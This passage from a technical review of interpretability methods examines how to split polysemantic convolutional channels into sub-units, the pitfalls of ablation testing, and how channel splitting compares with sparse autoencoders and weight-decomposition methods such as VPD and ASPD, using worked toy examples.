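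No one seems to have published a version of this test for a split convolutional channel. The terrier and cylinder experiment by Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez comes close, but it kept one meaning's circuit and removed the rest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) treats faithfulness and completeness as separate requirements. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated (switched off or replaced), and complete if ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour.

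Kwon et al. and Cao et al. already check their circuits by switching off upstream channels. One could adapt either check by measuring the effect on each of the channel's meanings separately.

The closest test comes from language models. Avrahamy and colleagues took a neuron's incoming weights $w$ and removed one of the directions $v$ that ROTATE had found:

$$w_{\text{ablated}} = w - (w \cdot v)\, v .$$

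Each of the neuron's top 1,000 examples was assigned to the direction that matched it best. Removing that direction brought the neuron's activation close to zero, while removing a different one left it near its original level. A good split should produce this pattern, but the result partly follows from how the examples were assigned. For an input $x$, the ablation subtracts $(w \cdot v)(v \cdot x)$, and each example was assigned to the direction with the largest $v \cdot x$. Independently labelled examples would make the evidence stronger.

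*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) did use separate labels for the two senses of a word. In GPT-2, ablating the neurons selective for one sense made sentences using that sense harder to predict, raising perplexity by 0.55. Perplexity on sentences using the other sense changed by only −0.10. However, these were separate neurons, and the missing test concerns separate inputs to the same neuron.

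### How far to trust ablation scores

The result of such a test may depend on what replaces the missing activation. Suppose the snout channel in the toy example averages 0.2 over all images. A car doesn't activate this channel, so setting the activation to zero leaves the response to a car unchanged, while replacing it with the average (mean ablation) adds 0.4.

In language models, the choice of ablation method can decide whether a circuit seems to work. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) selected circuits by replacing activations outside them with those from an altered prompt. Under mean ablation instead, two circuits for completing code documentation scored 0.00, while a third scored 0.92. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work by Miller and colleagues that also found that results depend strongly on the ablation method.

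Mean ablation can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Causal scrubbing instead replaces activations with activations from other real inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. For a car sub-unit, one could take the wheel signal from an image of another car whose wheels are in the same place. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) still used mean ablation, after finding that even part of causal scrubbing was much harder to pass.

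A test also needs the right comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random ones of equal size, and every circuit beat all of its random counterparts. But Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show that beating random circuits is not enough, because a circuit can matter to the model and still be hardly specific to its task. They studied circuits made of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, for six tasks in five language models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size. But with one attribution method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. With another method, the difference was 5.4 points.

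For a split channel, the equivalent mistake would be to show that the dog inputs affect dogs more than random inputs do, without also checking how they affect cars. The formula above includes both effects.

Li and Subramani also found that the two attribution methods often identified different circuits for the same task, with an average overlap of 0.23. This disagreement matters less for splits based on one convolution, where the contributions are exact, but it could affect circuits traced over several layers.

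A method could also produce a split that passes every test on one collection of photographs, yet produce different sub-units on another. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this stability as separate from faithfulness and measure it by repeating the analysis on resampled data. Bağcı and colleagues ran DUNE on three random samples of tokens from the same photographs, and its C-Score had a standard deviation of 0.52. The average quality of the sub-units was therefore stable, but individual sub-units could still have changed between samples.

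## When does splitting by upstream channels fail?

Splitting a channel by its inputs works best when each meaning comes from its own set of upstream channels and each of those channels has a single meaning, but real networks violate both conditions.

### Upstream channels with several meanings

Dreyer and colleagues assume a separate circuit for each meaning, but acknowledge that the units in a circuit can be polysemantic too. Suppose the wheel channel in the toy example also detects eyes. The car's contributions are still (3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1), but the contributions for a dog whose eyes activate this channel at 1 are now (0, 2, 0, 4, 3, 1). Their cosine similarity rises from 0.05 to 0.24, which is still low enough for a clustering method to find two groups. The problem comes when the weights are divided, because you can't tell from the wheel-or-eye channel's contribution whether it detected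 a wheel or an eye.

With a margin of 0.5, DUNE gives each sub-unit half of this channel's weight. The table compares this split with another exact split, in which a sub-unit's weight can be negative.

| | Original | DUNE: car | DUNE: dog | Signed: car | Signed: dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| window weight | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| wheel-or-eye weight | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| car body weight | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
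| snout weight | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| fur weight | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| edge weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bias | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| output, car image | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| output, dog image | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 |

The signed split separates the two images perfectly by using fur to cancel the response to eyes. However, the original channel has no inhibition from fur, so the car sub-unit no longer shows which connections the network uses to detect cars. The cancellation also depends on eyes and fur appearing together, so a human eye without fur would activate the car sub-unit at 2.

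Another possible remedy is to work forwards from the input, splitting each layer before moving on to the next. DUNE adds a channel's sub-units together before the next layer, so a second split would see only their total. One would have to keep their separate values too. Write $z_{i,g}$ for the value of sub-unit $g$ of upstream channel $i$, and $z_i$ for the channel's total. Its contribution then divides into

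$$c_{i,g} = \begin{cases} w_i\, z_{i,g} & \text{if } z_i > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the wheel sub-unit gives 3 and the eye sub-unit gives −1, the wheel-or-eye channel outputs 2. With a weight of 2, the channel contributes 4, with 6 from wheels and −2 from eyes. These contributions add up exactly, but the sub-units must share one ReLU that acts on their total.

Splitting the upstream channels first would help only if those splits were good. The first convolutional layer reads the red, green and blue values of the pixels, which carry little information about meaning when summed over a kernel. Any mistakes in splitting one layer would carry over to the next. Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering whole circuits instead of a single layer's contributions, but leave this to future work.

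### Features spread over many channels

In InceptionV1, several dog channels in mixed4d also carry the car feature. Splitting each of them would produce several car sub-units instead of a single car detector. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy, which arises because DUNE splits every unit independently. They suggest removing highly correlated sub-units, but note that this would make the network less faithful to the original.

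Merging two car sub-units from different channels is lossless only if one's output is always a fixed multiple of the other's. Suppose the first sub-unit outputs 5 for each of two cars, while the second outputs 6 for one car and 4 for the other. Replacing the second with a copy of the first would make the second channel too low by 1 for one car and too high by 1 for the other. An analyst could instead group the sub-units under one label and leave the weights alone, which preserves the output but doesn't simplify the network.

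A feature spread thinly across many channels may not appear in the split at all. Suppose a car raises each of 100 channels by 0.2, while everything else in the photographs makes each channel vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the channels then rises by 20 against a standard deviation of 10, so a later layer that adds them up can detect cars fairly well. In any single channel, though, the rise is only 0.2 standard deviations, so cars would be only slightly more common than usual among its strongest activations and would probably not form a cluster.

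Hesse and colleagues recognise that networks encode some concepts in combinations of channels, but argue that each channel still carries some information, which could also count as a concept. That is reasonable for explaining a particular channel, but it doesn't help someone find everything the network encodes about cars.

### One meaning with several routes

The dog-head channel has the opposite problem, since its two pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads would produce two clusters for one meaning. Photographs of intermediate cases could help identify such splits. Dogs turn their heads through every angle, so the contribution vectors from dog photographs might form a continuous band between (5, 0) and (0, 5), whereas few photographs show anything halfway between a dog and a car. K-means would still cut the band in two, but HDBSCAN might keep it whole.

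This test isn't conclusive, because the two pathways inhibit each other. A dog facing the camera might activate neither strongly, leaving a gap even though the meaning is the same.

One could also merge clusters whose images have similar effects on later layers. Left-facing and right-facing poodles should both raise the network's score for poodles. But wheels and car windows both raise the score for cars, so this rule could also merge two distinct meanings.

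### The same channels in different arrangements

Splitting by upstream channels can also fail when two meanings use the same channels in different places. For example, a channel might read from a disc detector and a bar detector, each through a kernel with weights (1, 0, 1) from top to bottom. A lollipop has a disc above a bar, and a pendulum has a bar above a disc. If every detected part has strength 2, both objects give contributions of (2, 2), so their cosine similarity is 1.

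Keeping the positions separate solves this. With entries for disc at the top, disc at the bottom, bar at the top and bar at the bottom, the lollipop gives (2, 0, 0, 2) and the pendulum gives (0, 2, 2, 0), so their similarity is 0. But the longer vectors may also separate two views of the same object, such as a lollipop held upright and then upside down.

A 1×1 kernel has only one position, so this problem can't arise within the layers that DUNE currently covers. But if a 3×3 convolution in the preceding layer has already combined lollipops and pendulums into one channel, the 1×1 layer receives a polysemantic input.

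Hesse and colleagues also add up contributions over the whole image, which can mix separate objects. If a photograph shows the original toy car on the left and the toy dog on the right, the contributions add up to (3, 2, 1, 4, 3, 2), which matches neither object alone. DUNE avoids this by treating each position as a separate activation.

### Meanings outside the strongest activations

A channel's strongest activations can't show what it responds to negatively. Suppose a convolution gives 5 for dogs and −4 for ships, and a skip connection adds 6 for ships. The convolution has a large effect on ships, because it lowers what the next layer receives from 6 to 2. But ships would not appear among the images with the highest convolution outputs, and the final activation of 2 might be too weak to put them among the channel's top images.

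There is some evidence of two-sided units in language models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided a small model's weights into components and found that some seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the component's input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

Clustering both the most negative and the most positive pre-activations would reveal such cases. For the ship, the contribution vector would also need a separate entry for the skip connection. Sampling the middle of the range could reveal meanings that produce weak positive activations. Each addition brings in more activations that may have no clear meaning, so the clusters may become harder to interpret.

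### Channels or directions

Researchers disagree about whether a single channel is the right thing to split. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long, and uses polysemantic parts. DUNE makes the parts less polysemantic, but it makes the description even longer by splitting each unit into eight sub-units.

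The main alternative is to look for directions, as sparse autoencoders do. One dictionary feature could then represent the car that was spread over 100 channels. The argument for channels is that the ReLU acts on each one separately, so they are part of how the network computes. Hesse and colleagues also object that a sparse autoencoder only approximates the network and doesn't explain individual neurons.

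The approximation can make a model worse at predicting text. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an experiment in which a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features replaced one layer of GPT-4. The model then predicted text only as well as it would have with 10% of its original training compute.

Dictionaries may also learn something other than the layer's own computation. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on a small language model's original activations to replace its four multilayer perceptrons (the blocks of neurons between attention layers). When each transcoder received those original activations, the best set raised the prediction loss by only 0.18. When each instead received activations that included the earlier transcoders' errors, sets trained this way raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5.

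The features can also change between runs. In the stability test by Bağcı and colleagues, the average similarity across runs was 59% for the BatchTopK SAE and 13% for the JumpReLU SAE, far lower than for the Archetypal SAE or DUNE.

Larger dictionaries can also split one meaning into several features, as a splitting method might do to the dog-head channel. Bushnaq and colleagues found that 57% of the features in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a version eight times as large.

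### Decomposing the weights

A third approach, attribution-based parameter decomposition (Braun et al.), decomposes the weights of the whole network. It treats all the weights as one long vector and splits it into components that add up to the original. Each component should be as simple as possible, and only a few should be needed for any one input. The method estimates how much each component contributes to an output, runs the network with only the top few, and trains those components to reproduce that output. It recovered the known mechanisms in three kinds of toy model, including some mechanisms that spanned several layers.

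Learning a full set of weights for every component is expensive. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, stochastic parameter decomposition made the approach more practical by using simpler pieces and by learning which ones matter for each input. For a single weight matrix $W$, the decomposition is

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

The vector $v_c$ determines how component $c$ reads from the upstream channels, and $u_c$ determines how it writes to the channels in the next layer. A DUNE sub-unit also has this form, but its $u_c$ is 1 for its own channel and 0 for all others. Weight decomposition removes that restriction. If an upstream car detector feeds three dog channels with a weight of 1 each, DUNE could produce three car sub-units, whereas one component with $u_c = (1, 1, 1)$ could hold all three connections.

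To decide which components matter, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) turns the others down by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. Its successor, VPD, by Bushnaq and colleagues, also searches for the combinations of reductions that change the output most. This search is meant to keep the method from producing narrow components that work only when all the others are off.

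Redundancy remains difficult for methods based on ablation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* warns that a network may compensate for a lost component, so that removing it doesn't change the output even though the component normally helps produce it. If either of two car components is enough to produce the output, the method could mark one as important and ignore the other.

Polysemanticity can return too. If a car and a dog reach the same channel through different inputs, their components have the same $u$ but different reading vectors, and

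$$u v_{\text{car}}^\top + u v_{\text{dog}}^\top = u\,(v_{\text{car}} + v_{\text{dog}})^\top .$$

The sum is as simple in form as either part, so the method doesn't favor separating them. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of inputs on which a component matters. For a component that is fully important on $n$ inputs and irrelevant on the rest, the penalty is proportional to $n \log_2(1+n)$. One component for 100 cars and 100 dogs would have a penalty of about 1,530, while two separate components would have a total penalty of about 1,332.

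The same penalty would favour separating left-facing dog heads from right-facing ones. Weight decomposition therefore doesn't distinguish a channel with two meanings from a channel with one meaning computed through two pathways. It is meant to find separate mechanisms, and by that standard the left-facing and right-facing pathways may well count as two.

### Exactness and scale

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD used about 10,000 components, of which an average of 205 mattered for each word or word fragment. Making eight times as many components available hardly changed how many VPD used, which suggests that it doesn't keep dividing features as the dictionaries tend to.

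The other objections to dictionaries still apply to VPD. Its components and a correction term add up exactly to the original weights, but keeping only the components that matter for an input gives an approximation. Running the model this way reduced its performance to the level it would have reached with about 12% of its training compute. The components also varied between runs, with an average similarity of 0.28. Their reading and writing vectors, taken separately, scored about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for features from conventionally trained transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues think a network may have many equally good decompositions.

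*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) addresses this ambiguity by combining weights with directions. Its method, ASPD, learns a dictionary of activation features and pairs each feature with one weight component, which is active only when the feature is. ASPD also trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix being studied, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of the network.

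Cao, Pruinelli and Thai compared the methods using the same kind of odd-one-out test that Bağcı and colleagues used on Gemma. On a matrix from Qwen-3-8B, the judge was right 57% of the time for ASPD and 22% for VPD, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing selected ASPD components also affected the intended features much more specifically than removing random ones. But ASPD doesn't require its components to add up to the original weights, so it lacks the exactness that makes DUNE attractive. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai also show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, so there is no sharp distinction between decomposing activations and decomposing weights.

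Decomposing only what the network uses for chosen inputs takes less computation than decomposing all of it. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) does this by adding one large component that handles everything else. Vigouroux and Sharkey used it to extract the part of a four-layer language model that processes CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation needed for the published full decomposition.

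This comes closest to the aim of splitting a single channel, because it lets an analyst study a few behaviours without explaining the whole network. For channel 1660, the analyst could choose photographs of clocks and cauliflowers as inputs. But these larger tests all used language models, and Bushnaq and colleagues list vision models as future work.
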